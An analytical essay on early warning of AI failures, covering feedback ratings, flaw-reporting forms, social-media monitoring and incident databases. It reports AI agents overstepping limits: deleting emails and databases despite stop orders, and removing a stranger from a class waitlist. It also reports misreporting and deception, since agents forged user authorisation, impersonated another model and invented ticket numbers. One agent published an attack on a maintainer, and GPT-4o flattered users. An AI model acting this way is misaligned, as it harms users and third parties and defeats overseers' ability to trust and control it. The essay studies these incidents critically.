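Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they plan to leave their job and put their savings into a friend's restaurant. One answer calls the plan brave and inspiring. Another asks how they'll pay the rent if the restaurant takes a year to make money. The first may well get more approval, because people press the button before they open the restaurant. If 60% of ratings for the cautious answer are positive and 75% for the flattering one, a switch from caution to flattery will look like a 15-point improvement. (These numbers are invented.)

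Something similar probably happened with GPT-4o. In the April update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, which make highly rated kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

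OpenAI also used thumbs ratings as one measure in its A/B tests, so user approval was part of both the training target and the test. A good result could show that the training had worked, but it was weak evidence that the new model was better for people. A provider that used a training signal as its alarm after launch would have the same problem.

Ratings are still worth collecting. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a sudden increase in them deserves attention. But a steady or rising approval rate should not reassure the company. OpenAI has said it will give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should be a better guide but takes longer to measure, and that delay is a serious drawback in an early warning system. A classifier could detect an increase in flattering answers sooner, regardless of how users rated them.

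### Who reports and who stays silent

Claude Code's users are unusually good at reporting faults. Many are professional programmers, who can see when code doesn't run, try the same task again, and write a clear description of what happened. Other chatbot users have much less evidence that something has gone wrong. A tenant who gets a wrong answer about their rights may move out without ever learning that they could have stayed. Someone whose delusions a chatbot encourages may think it is the only one who understands them. And a person who loses money to an AI-generated scam can't report it through the product's feedback button, because they never used the product.

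Users are most likely to report a failure when it is obvious and annoying. Several of the worst harms are neither, so the coding cases don't show that users will generally report failures.

Voluntary reporting has a much longer record in drug safety, where most suspected side effects appear to go unreported. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of this underreporting. The median rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. If a regulator received 30 reports of a side effect, the median would imply about 500 cases, but that middle range would allow anything from about 170 to 1,500. There is no good reason to assume that AI products have the same rate. Still, these figures show that a count of reports is a poor guide to the number of people harmed unless someone has measured what share of them report it.

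Under-reporting is a bigger problem for early warning because the share of harm that gets reported probably varies. If it were constant, a doubling of reports would still mean a doubling of harm. A news story about a chatbot could prompt people to report things that happened months ago. A fault that mainly affects teenagers might produce fewer reports than a rarer, less serious one that affects programmers.

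*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts. It found that many AI researchers didn't know about the available channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of problem. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, which could deter an employee who wants to report a failure at work. Some researchers post what they find on social media instead, so public posts can contain warnings that never reach a company's own forms.

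Most people are unlikely to search for a specialist form to report an AI flaw. They might instead complain to the company's customer support or to a consumer protection agency, where the first person to read the complaint may know little about AI. A warning system that collects only formal flaw reports would miss these complaints, so a company should also check its billing disputes, cancellations and support tickets for signs of harm.

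### What makes a report usable

OpenAI's experience with Codex, its coding tool, shows how much the details in user reports matter. In autumn 2025, public complaints about Codex increased, although the company saw no immediate evidence of a problem in its own usage or its main product metrics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the investigation that followed. Engineers upgraded the tool's feedback command so that users could specify the type of problem and the company could link each report to the computers that had handled the conversation. Staff were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

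OpenAI found several small faults behind the complaints, but no single large one that explained them. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. A bug that made Codex switch languages mid-sentence affected less than 0.25% of sessions, few enough that an average across all users could easily hide it. People also complained that tasks were taking much longer. OpenAI's overall figures showed that response times had improved, but individual reports revealed that Codex was sometimes retrying tasks with longer and longer time limits. The complaints and the figures could both be right, because users were describing how long whole tasks took, while the figures measured response times.

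The investigation still missed a fault that had been present since 1 October 2025. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* gives a user's account of it. Codex was removing settings that other programs use to find certain software libraries. On some computers, those programs then switched to much slower methods without displaying an error. A test calculation that should have taken about a quarter of a second took 2.7 seconds. Fitch reported the fault on 8 January 2026, 99 days after it shipped, with the likely cause, measurements and a way to reproduce it. OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

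One quick repair doesn't prove that every detailed report will get the same treatment, and few users could have done Fitch's investigation. But even a short report can save engineers a lot of time. "Claude has become stupid" gives them almost nothing to investigate. In an invented example of a better report, a user affected by the idle-session bug writes that on 8 April they left a session for 70 minutes and Claude then read the same file four times, that this happened on all three attempts, and that a new session worked normally. If the user added the version number, an engineer could try to reproduce the problem immediately. The time of the failure would help the engineer find the right logs, and a sentence about the consequences would help them decide how urgently to look.

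Existing forms often fail to collect this information. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location, and whether the person reached it through a website, a direct software connection or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to an open text box. The forms range from 7 fields to 53. Longer forms help those who receive reports but discourage people from submitting them.

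FLARE-AI, the open-source reporting system that Longpre and colleagues propose, is designed to satisfy both. It requires only six fields, although a detailed report can use up to 30. The form begins with three yes-or-no questions.

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions exploit it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

The answers to the first two questions determine which ones come next, so someone reporting a chatbot's bad medical advice doesn't have to answer questions about an attacker's methods. A yes to the third question stops the normal process and directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing or sending the evidence may be illegal.

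The form can also collect steps to reproduce the problem, supporting files, and a session identifier that lets a developer find the relevant log. Users who don't know a technical detail can choose "unknown" instead of guessing. The form asks separately how severe the flaw is for an individual and for society. Researchers had pointed out that a problem such as sycophancy can look minor in one conversation and become serious across millions. On a form with a single severity scale, users could easily have underrated GPT-4o's flattery.

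When the report is finished, the user can download it or send it to several developers, security organisations and incident databases at once. This would be especially useful for a flaw that affects many companies' models, since recipients rarely share reports with one another. But sending reports so widely could also create more duplicates. Security researchers warned that similar reports with slightly different wording might flood the system, and suggested grouping reports by meaning rather than looking for exact copies.

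FLARE-AI's designers tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or helps companies respond faster. It still relies on users for much of the information a company already has. For a fault within a single product, a feedback button that automatically attaches the version, time and session would be easier to use, provided the user agrees to share the conversation. A separate form makes more sense for flaws that affect several companies, for people who don't trust the provider, and for those harmed by a product they never used.

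## Can public posts give early warning?

People who would never fill in a company's report form often post screenshots of AI failures on social media. Anyone can read these posts, so researchers and governments can look for AI incidents without asking a provider for its logs. Other fields tried using the public to detect problems long before chatbots existed, with widely varying results.

Some of that work belongs to crisis informatics, the study of how people and agencies use information technology in emergencies. Christine Hagar, an information scientist, coined the name in 2006. Two cases show why researchers in the field are both hopeful and wary about public posts. After the Virginia Tech shooting in 2007, people on several websites together correctly identified all 32 victims before the university released its list. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, Reddit users wrongly identified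 a missing student as a suspect. In both cases people already knew there was an emergency, whereas an early warning system has the harder job of working out from the posts whether there is one.

### Earthquakes

In *Earthquake Shakes Twitter Users* (2010), Takeshi Sakaki, Makoto Okazaki and Yutaka Matsuo treated every Twitter user in Japan as an unreliable earthquake sensor. Their program searched for posts containing the Japanese words for "earthquake" or "shaking". They then used a classifier to separate reports of tremors from posts about other things, such as an earthquake conference or a handshake.

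About 35% of the posts the classifier accepted were wrong, so a single post was weak evidence. But if posts are independent, the chance that *n* of them are all wrong is 0.35ⁿ. The researchers therefore put the probability of a real earthquake at 1 − 0.35ⁿ, which is 65% for one post, 88% for two and 99.5% for five.

Over two months in 2009, Japan had 25 earthquakes of intensity 3 or more on its national scale, strong enough for most people indoors to feel. The program detected 24 of them, 20 within a minute. It emailed its subscribers well before the Japan Meteorological Agency's announcements were on the air, which typically took about six minutes. (Japan's separate warning system, based on seismographs, is faster than either.)

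The formula works only if people post what they felt themselves and don't repeat what they have read, because copies of a mistaken post are no better evidence than the original. Posts about earthquakes nearly met this condition, but Sakaki and his co-authors found much more copying in posts about a new Nintendo game.

The US Geological Survey tried a simpler method, which *Twitter earthquake detection* (Paul Earle, Daniel Bowden and Michelle Guy, 2011) describes. Its detector counted tweets containing the word "earthquake" and sent an alert when the recent average rose far enough above the longer-term one. In five months it found 48 earthquakes around the world and raised two false alarms. About 75% of the detections came within two minutes of the earthquake's start, considerably faster than seismic detection in regions with few seismographs.

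The Survey's own catalogue listed 5,175 earthquakes in those five months, so the detector's sensitivity was below 1%, though its precision was 96%. Most of the missed earthquakes were too weak or too remote for many people to feel, so the low sensitivity was less serious than it sounds. The Survey could calculate both figures because seismographs gave it ground truth, an independent record of what had happened.

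### Flu and drug side effects

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, also tried to use people's online behaviour to detect an event before officials could count it, but it used searches instead of posts. Google's engineers compared 50 million common search terms with 1,152 official data points on visits to American doctors for flu-like illness, and kept the 45 terms that fitted best. Google's estimates were ready in about a day, while the official figures took a week or two.

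*The Parable of Google Flu*, published in 2014 by David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy, Gary King and Alessandro Vespignani, examined what went wrong with Google Flu Trends. Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season. Google's revised version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and at one point in the winter of 2012–13 its estimate was more than double the official figure.

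One cause was how Google chose the terms. With 50 million candidates and so few data points, many terms will match the flu data by chance or because they share a season with flu, as searches about high-school basketball do. Another was that Google kept changing its search engine. If it began suggesting flu treatments to people who typed "cough", flu searches could rise even if no more people were sick. Press coverage of a bad flu season may also have prompted healthy people to search, but Lazer and his co-authors pointed out that this couldn't explain errors that lasted more than two years.

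They also showed that a simple forecast from old official figures beat Flu Trends, with an average error of 0.311 percentage points against 0.486. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the search data were useful, but only as a supplement to a slower and more reliable count. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

WEB-RADR, a European project that ran from 2014 to 2017, looked for drug side effects on Twitter and Facebook. In the main test, reported in 2018, Ola Caster and colleagues collected 4.3 million posts about the drugs in their larger test set, which contained 200 side effects that safety experts had already confirmed. They then checked whether standard statistical methods would have picked out those side effects from the posts.

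The methods did no better than chance on the posts. The usual score for this kind of test is the probability that a method ranks a real side effect above a spurious one, so guessing would score 0.5. The posts scored between 0.47 and 0.53. Reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of suspected side effects, scored between 0.64 and 0.69 for the same drugs and years. At best, the posts gave warning of 31 of the 200 side effects before experts had recognised them, compared with 66 for VigiBase. In its final recommendations, the project advised against using Twitter and Facebook for broad searches, but said they might have some value in narrow areas such as drug abuse and the use of medicines in pregnancy.

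### Which failures people can report together

An earthquake suits this method because thousands of people feel it in the same minute and immediately call it by the same name. That word is otherwise fairly rare, so the burst of posts is easy to see. Drug side effects lack these advantages. People start taking a drug on different days and feel ill days or weeks later. They may blame something they ate, misspell the drug's name, or describe the symptom in slang that a program doesn't recognise.

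An outage of a popular chatbot is the closest AI equivalent of an earthquake, because users notice it at once and can describe it in two words. The decline of Claude Code in spring 2026 was more like a drug side effect, because three separate faults gave different users different symptoms at different times. A detector that counted complaints might have shown that something was wrong, but not what the faults were or how many there were.

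Incidents in which AI agents delete files or ignore instructions fall in between. The victim usually notices quickly, knows which product did it, and can post the evidence. But each case happens to a different person on a different day, so there may never be a burst of posts. A warning system has to find single posts among millions. Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, set out to do this.

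### Searching X for scheming

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by an AI system. Goals are misaligned if they differ from the intentions or interests of the people who developed or deployed the system. Pursuit is covert if the system hides its activities, aims or abilities from human oversight. The study also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may have only one of these two properties. An agent that openly deletes files after its user has told it not to would qualify, so the study's total is not a count of covert scheming alone.

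The researchers collected posts from X, formerly Twitter, between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, and narrowed them down in four steps.

| Step | What was left | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Posts that mention AI and either scheming or a strong reaction, with an image or a link to a chat | 3,391,950 |
| Fast language model | Posts that might describe scheming-related behaviour | 183,420 |
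| Stronger language model | Posts scoring at least 5 out of 9 for evidence | 895 |
| Deduplication | Separate incidents | 698 |

The search required an image or a chat link because the researchers wanted the actual words or commands exchanged with the AI system, not just someone's opinion of it. They told the fast model to keep borderline posts. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text and any screenshots, but was told to choose the lower score when unsure, treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors, and reject jokes, advertisements, complaints about political bias, and behaviour that the user had deliberately provoked.

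A post scores 5 if it gives clear evidence and scheming-related behaviour is a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error, though the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor, or the source somewhat doubtful. A 7 requires evidence that would concern a sceptical expert, and a 9 is for cases that any safety researcher would immediately recognise as serious.

To remove duplicates, the program first grouped posts with similar wording. It then merged groups that mentioned the same product doing the same kind of thing, such as Claude deleting data, within 60 days, if their wording overlapped a little. Finally, the researchers reviewed every group of three or more posts. They call this step manual, but they list Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for it.

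One story shows why the study needed to remove duplicates. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets AI models act through a person's own accounts, deleted or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, and ignored her orders to stop. The story accounted for 112 of the 895 posts and more than half of the duplicates the study removed.

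The merging sometimes combined separate incidents and sometimes counted the same incident twice. The software had grouped six posts about Claude deleting data, but the review found that they described six different events. Five posts about Replit, a coding service, were counted as five incidents, but the study describes one as a later report of a database deletion already on the list and another as a follow-up to a codebase that Replit had wiped. A third was a round-up of several companies' failures. These errors are few compared with the total of 698, but they matter more in a count of incidents for a single product.

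The deleted database in the Replit posts, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, matches one that the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin lost in July 2025. That was three months before the study's window opened, but the study dated the incident by a post from 21 October. A count of posts can include old events that people are still discussing. This is harmless in an archive, but misleading if the count is used for early warning.

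### What the incidents were like

Only one incident scored 8, and none scored 9. In that incident, an AI agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a blog post attacking him by name. The agent's owner later shared its standing instructions, which didn't call for anything like this.

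Most incidents were less dramatic. Claude wrote a message that appeared to come from the user and authorised it to publish a website, then told the user that the user had sent it. Another agent was asked to start Claude Opus, failed, and pretended to be Opus for seven hours. For months, xAI's chatbot Grok gave one user invented ticket numbers and waiting times for a review process that did not exist.

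Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the harm was limited or easy to reverse. The serious cases, such as one in which Claude Code destroyed a system holding two and a half years of students' work, were the hardest to classify as scheming. A model may run the same command whether it has misunderstood an instruction or is pursuing a different goal. The researchers acknowledge this and advise extra caution where the main evidence is a model's written reasoning, since that reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour.

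The cause of an incident matters less for early warning than for research on scheming. A company whose product is deleting customers' files needs to know about it whatever the cause. But a government trying to decide whether AI systems are becoming harder to control needs to know the cause, and a screenshot can rarely establish it.

### How well the scoring worked

To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts, and nine language models then rated the same posts three times each. The researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes larger differences more heavily. On this scale, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, the highest of the nine models, and its ratings were also the most consistent across runs.

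The result shows that the model applied the scoring rules about as the experts would have, but not that it judges posts better than people do. The consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores, and an average is steadier than either expert alone, so it is easier to agree with. The researchers also picked the best of nine models on the same 52 posts they used to report its score, which tends to inflate the winner's score.

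The researchers selected the 52 posts to include examples of each behaviour they had identified, along with posts that contained none. In the real data, only about one pre-screened post in 205 qualified. If the model had wrongly passed one harmless post in 400, those mistakes would have made up about half of the 895 posts it passed. A check on 52 posts is too small to rule out that error rate. A better check would have experts read a random sample of the 895 and another of the posts the model rejected.

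The check also covered only the scoring. Nobody knows how many real incidents the fast model filtered out, or how many the keyword search missed because users described the problem in unexpected words. The method's sensitivity is therefore unknown even for X, let alone for AI use as a whole.

### Did the risk grow fivefold?

The study found 65 incidents in its first 32 days and 319 in its last 32, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose only 1.3-fold, and posts that passed pre-screening by the first language model rose 1.7-fold. The share of pre-screened posts that qualified as incidents rose from 0.21% to 0.61%.

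These comparisons are the paper's strongest evidence that the increase is unlikely to be entirely due to people talking about AI more. But both measure talk, while the relevant exposure is how much people used AI agents and how much those agents had permission to do. OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and several more capable coding models followed over the winter. If people gave agents five times as many tasks in March as in October, the same failure rate per task would have produced nearly the whole increase.

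Publicity could also have contributed. The matplotlib dispute and the deletion of Yue's emails both happened in February, within the study's final 32 days. Deduplication removes copies of a famous story but not different, genuine stories that people posted only because they had just read the famous one. Publicity would also help explain why incidents rose faster than complaints, since readers who had seen other people's screenshots would know what kind of evidence to post.

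Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept most of this. They list greater use of agents and changes in reporting as possible causes, and say their method can't determine how prone a model is to scheming without the number of interactions in which it could have schemed but didn't. Only the companies that run the models have that number. They could publish it, at least as an index, without revealing anyone's conversations.

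The scores are another reason for caution. Of the 698 incidents, 516 (74%) had the lowest qualifying score, 5. Raising the threshold to 6 would leave 182, and raising it to 7 would leave 30, so a small shift in the model's scoring could change the total a great deal. The scoring instructions describe scores of 7 to 9 as the ones that should indicate trends reliably over time, but the headline increase includes every incident that scored 5 or higher. Separate trend lines for each score would show whether the stronger evidence had grown as fast as the weaker.

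The authors also expect their total to be too low. Many users don't recognise strange behaviour or don't bother to post about it, and professional programmers may be unable to share their employer's work. X attracts technology workers and AI enthusiasts, so the study probably found a larger share of the failures in coding than of those in healthcare or schools. All of this is plausible, but a count far below the true number can still include false positives.

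The study's strongest result is that several behaviours previously seen mainly in laboratory experiments, such as an agent bypassing a restriction or lying about its work, also happen in ordinary use. A few well-documented cases are enough to establish this, so the result does not depend on the trend. The study did not find models deliberately underperforming on tests or faking good behaviour during training, which is unsurprising because customers neither test nor train the models.

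### Faked and coordinated posts

On 11 September 2014, people in St Mary Parish, Louisiana, received text messages warning of toxic fumes from a chemical plant. Dozens of Twitter accounts posted hundreds of messages about an explosion there that had not happened, along with a doctored image of CNN's website. In his 2015 article *The Agency*, the journalist Adrian Chen linked the hoax to a Russian organisation whose business was running fake accounts.

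A detector that treated the posts as independent would have rated the explosion as almost certainly real. Under the Japanese formula, five posts would have put the probability at 99.5%, although all the accounts together amounted to one unreliable sensor. Someone could plausibly stage a similar campaign about a chatbot, since AI companies have competitors, critics and investors with money at stake.

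Deduplication gives the scheming study some protection against fabricated posts, because a hundred posts about one invented event should be counted as a single incident. It would do much less against posts about a hundred different invented events. One person can also edit the text in a screenshot in a few minutes. Claude can judge whether a screenshot is plausible, but this won't catch a competent fake.

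The authors recommend giving priority to the links chatbot companies create for shared conversations, which they say can't be doctored. Even a genuine link may omit the user's standing instructions, which could have told the chatbot to play a villain. Coding agents often run in a command window that offers no such link, so many of the most damaging cases are documented only by screenshots.

The study compares its data to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors report suspected side effects to the British medicines regulator. The regulator can't vouch for every report, but the collection is still useful, which is a fair defence of working with imperfect reports. However, the Yellow Card form is structured and collects contact details, so staff can ask questions. WEB-RADR also suggests that formal reports can be informative when posts about the same drugs are not.

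Investigators could help verify individual posts by asking the person who posted a screenshot for the full transcript and enough detail for the provider to find the session in its logs. Sometimes there is also public evidence. In the matplotlib case, anyone could read the rejected code and the agent's blog post, so nobody had to rely on a screenshot.

### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now runs this kind of search as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In late August 2026 it announced that it had recorded 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) was typical of the headlines that followed.

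Comparing July with June makes the rise look more alarming than it was. The study had already found 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, so July's total was a return to the late-winter level after a quieter spring. According to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, the Observatory recorded 338 incidents in the 30 days to 7 August. That is 11.3 a day, only about 8% above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March.

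June's rate was about 5.3 a day, half the March peak, and the rate rose again in July. AI agents' behavior is unlikely to have improved that much in three months and then worsened. A change in how many people were using agents, which models they used or how willing they were to post seems at least as likely. The fall in spring and the rise in summer are therefore weak evidence about whether AI was getting safer or more dangerous.

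Even the running total is unclear. The Observatory had identified 1,664 incidents by 9 August. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 for 2026 alone, but also says that monitoring began the previous November. If the total includes incidents from 2025, the number for 2026 must be lower. A dated public list of incidents would show how many occurred in 2026 and let other researchers check for duplicates.

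According to Eastern Eye, software developers posted most of the cases from 2026. Most incidents caused no significant harm, but the Observatory rated a growing share as more severe because of how deceptive or misaligned the behaviour was. That trend may be more informative than the total number of incidents, since a general increase in posting would not obviously change the share of severe ones. It could still reflect publicity that favours dramatic stories, or agents with wider permissions.

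One of the new cases became public only because the user who had benefited from it chose to post about it. An Australian gym member's OpenClaw agent removed another member from the waiting list for a popular morning class so that its user could have the place. It did this without the user's knowledge, and later apologised but couldn't undo it. The person who lost their place had no way of knowing that an AI agent was responsible.

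The Observatory finds many cases that other collections don't. It recorded 464 incidents in June and July, while the AI Incident Database added 148 entries of all kinds between May and July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The two use different definitions, and the database relies largely on news coverage, which favours other kinds of event. Their totals shouldn't be added together, and automated collections can easily count the same incidents twice. The OECD's news monitor, for example, turned coverage of the Observatory's July figures into a new entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), although the Observatory had already counted the hundreds of incidents described.

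### A count or an alarm?

A program can read a post within minutes of its appearance, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that this speed could help governments respond to an emergency. They note that the European Union's AI Act gives companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident. But the study analysed five months of posts and did not measure the time from post to alert for any incident. Publicly, the Observatory has so far worked only as a count, and it published its July total on 28 August, four weeks after the month ended.

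Reading posts quickly also doesn't shorten the time before anyone posts. Yue could see her emails disappearing, but the user whom Grok misled about the review process didn't discover the truth for months. Public posts can give early warning of failures that users notice quickly, but they give late warning, or none, of failures that the AI system conceals well. This limitation matters for a project about scheming, because the most successful schemers would be the least likely to appear in its data.

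Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view of open sources in *Signals in the Noise*. They interviewed 14 specialists in AI security, intelligence and related fields, and ranked user-posted transcripts among the three most promising ways for outsiders to detect a loss of control, rating the method high for both feasibility and value. But they concluded that open sources alone can't detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because much of the best evidence is in companies' private records. The scheming study's lead author advised them, so their support for the method is not fully independent, which makes their conclusion about the limits of open sources more striking.

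They add that outsiders will see fewer traces as people move AI agents from cloud services to their own computers. This is true of network traffic and hosting records but less so of posts, because someone whose local agent wipes a hard drive can still complain about it online. For open-weight models, whose developers receive no logs, a public post may be the first evidence anyone gets.

The Observatory could give better early warning without finding many more incidents. With around 11 qualifying posts a day, two or three people could read each one on the day it appeared. In the original study, only 30 incidents in five months scored 7 or more, about one every five days, so staff would have time to contact the user in each case and ask the provider to check its logs. They could also track the count for each product separately. Ten more deletions in a week would barely show in the overall total,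 but would stand out if all ten involved the same coding tool just after an update.

That would count as early warning only if someone at the company received the message and acted on it sooner than they otherwise would have. The study says that public attention to Replit's deleted database forced the company to update its agent, so a post on X can lead to a repair. But that post went viral, and the company could hardly have missed it. The Observatory would be most useful for posts that few people have seen. To show how often it gives early warning, it could publish, for each serious case, when the user posted, when its software flagged the post, and whether the company already knew.

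## What can AI incident databases contribute?

Most entries in AI incident databases draw on existing accounts from journalists, courts or public agencies. This evidence is usually better than an unverified screenshot, but it arrives later. Databases also collect past cases, so a company can look up what went wrong elsewhere before the same thing happens to its own customers.

### How an event becomes an entry

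The AI Incident Database relies mainly on human judgement. Anyone can submit a link to a report, usually a news story. Editors decide whether the report describes a new incident, adds to one already listed, or falls outside the rules in their guide, which grows as unfamiliar cases arrive. The database held 1,597 incidents on 27 July 2026, when Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took a copy for *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, a study of company filings. By mid-September, the newest entry on the database's front page was number 1697.

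Some of the editors' choices have no right answer. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty part of the system came into use, and it is hard to say when the harm ended. An editor could count the scandal as one incident or as one for every family. Two databases could therefore describe the same events accurately and report very different totals.

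The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository, which Charlie Pownall started in 2019, also takes submissions from the public. Paeth and colleagues say that it indexes much the same kind of public report by different methods. Because it includes controversies, an entry doesn't have to describe one specific harmful event.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is almost entirely automatic. It draws on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or neither. The models then classify the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe only potential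 harm. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles say.

The monitor's methodology page gives an average of around 10 new entries a day in one place and 30 in another. Globaia, an organisation that catalogues AI risks, puts the total at over 14,000 entries, about nine times the size of the AI Incident Database, but this includes hazards and probably some duplicates. The monitor collects articles for four days after an event. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate entries, so a lawsuit that returns to the news twice could be recorded as three incidents.

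The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label incidents from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and harm, and then to rate their severity in a separate step. It doesn't collect incidents itself. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that the tracker has classified 1,600 incidents.

These four collections are therefore not independent sources. The tracker inherits every gap in the AI Incident Database, and the other three collections draw on much the same public reports. A rise in chatbot incidents across all four could still come from a single burst of press coverage. Mengesha and colleagues add that databases built from news tend to favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widely spread harm.

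### California's collision reports

For most AI products, nobody has a complete list of incidents to check a database against. Self-driving cars in California are an exception. Companies testing them on public roads must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year, or face penalties. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used the collision reports as ground truth to check the AI Incident Database.

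The database contained 75 autonomous vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with none in 57% of the months. The researchers compared its monthly counts with the official ones over what they say were 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74, so either the dates or the number must be wrong. The database never had more than four incidents in a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports in a single month.

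The two sets of counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Slow reporting doesn't explain the weak correlation. When the researchers shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation was 0.199, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

They then sorted each month into one of six phases, based on the number of incidents and the recent trend. The phases run from no evidence of incidents, through rare incidents and rapid growth, to a steady level that safety measures may or may not be reducing. The two series were in the same phase in 13 of the 85 months (15.3%). Given how often each series was in each phase, they would have matched by chance in 9.7% of months.

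Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0.062 means that agreement between the database and the official series was only about 6% of the way from chance to perfect. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months and the rules put those months in a phase that the official series never entered. But the two still agreed in only 13 of the other 39 months.

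The researchers also looked for lasting shifts in the level of each series. They found five in the official reports, only two of which appeared in the database.

| Shift in the official collision reports | Shift in the AI Incident Database |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | None |
| February 2021 | February 2021 |
| December 2021 | None |
| None | October 2022 |
| August 2023 | None |
| November 2024 | November 2024 |

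The withdrawal of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows how news coverage can mislead. In October 2023 one of its cars struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet, and Cruise suspended its operations. Its officially recorded collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But in the database, average incident levels for all autonomous vehicles were slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which the researchers attribute to press coverage. Although the rise was not statistically significant, someone relying on the database could have missed that a whole fleet had left the roads.

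The comparison makes the database look worse than it should, because the two sources cover different events. The official reports concern collisions in California, most of which would never make the news. The 75 database entries include crashes in other states and incidents with Tesla's driver-assistance software, which a human has to supervise. One entry is about the Waze navigation app during a wildfire, and another is about claims that Tesla misrepresented what its cars could do. Even a perfect record of such events would not closely track collisions in California.

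The study also compared monthly totals without matching individual collisions, so it doesn't show what share of serious crashes the database missed. That share would be more useful for early warning. Researchers could measure it by checking whether the database has an entry for every official report of an injury.

The study does establish that a monthly count from the database can't substitute for a count of collisions. The same is probably true for chatbots, where journalists are even less likely to hear about a typical failure, but there is no official record to check this against.

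Delay is a separate problem. Reports about autonomous vehicles appeared an average of 170 days after the incident. A few very late reports account for much of this, since the fitted delay curve implies a median of only about 17 days. Even 17 days is long for a warning system, because a fleet with a faulty update could drive a great many miles in that time.

### A deepfake surge seen in hindsight

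The same study analysed 296 deepfake incidents, in which someone used AI to imitate a real person's face or voice, from March 2017 to September 2025. The raw counts stayed close to zero until the end of 2022 and surged in 2023. After adjusting for exposure and publicity, the researchers placed the change in March 2022, about a year before the surge. If that date is right, the adjustment could make incident databases more useful for early warning.

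Deepfakes have no equivalent of California's collision reports, so nobody can check the date. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make either, so the researchers estimated exposure from stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and star the projects they like. They added up the stars for eight popular deepfake programs, halving each star's weight every two years. They measured publicity by how often people searched Google for "deepfake". A statistical model then estimated how many incidents to expect each month, and the adjusted series is how far the recorded number was above or below that estimate.

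GitHub stars are a weak measure of exposure. A programmer can star a project without ever running it, and thousands of people make deepfakes with phone apps without using GitHub. In the last eight months of the data, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, its highest rate, but the exposure-adjusted rate was back near its long-term average because the exposure estimate had grown so much. The researchers leave open whether deepfakes had become less risky relative to their use or the number of stars had simply grown faster than the incidents.

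The researchers describe their overall finding, a lasting move from a low level to a high one, as robust, and it did hold across a range of settings, but the date of the move changed. Reruns in which stars lost their value faster put the main break in February 2022, and even a rerun with the original two-year setting moved it to September 2021. When the researchers let the method divide the series into five periods instead of three, the jump came in January 2023, at about the same time as the surge in raw counts. Because the warning could come a year before the surge or at about the same time, it is of little use for deciding when to act.

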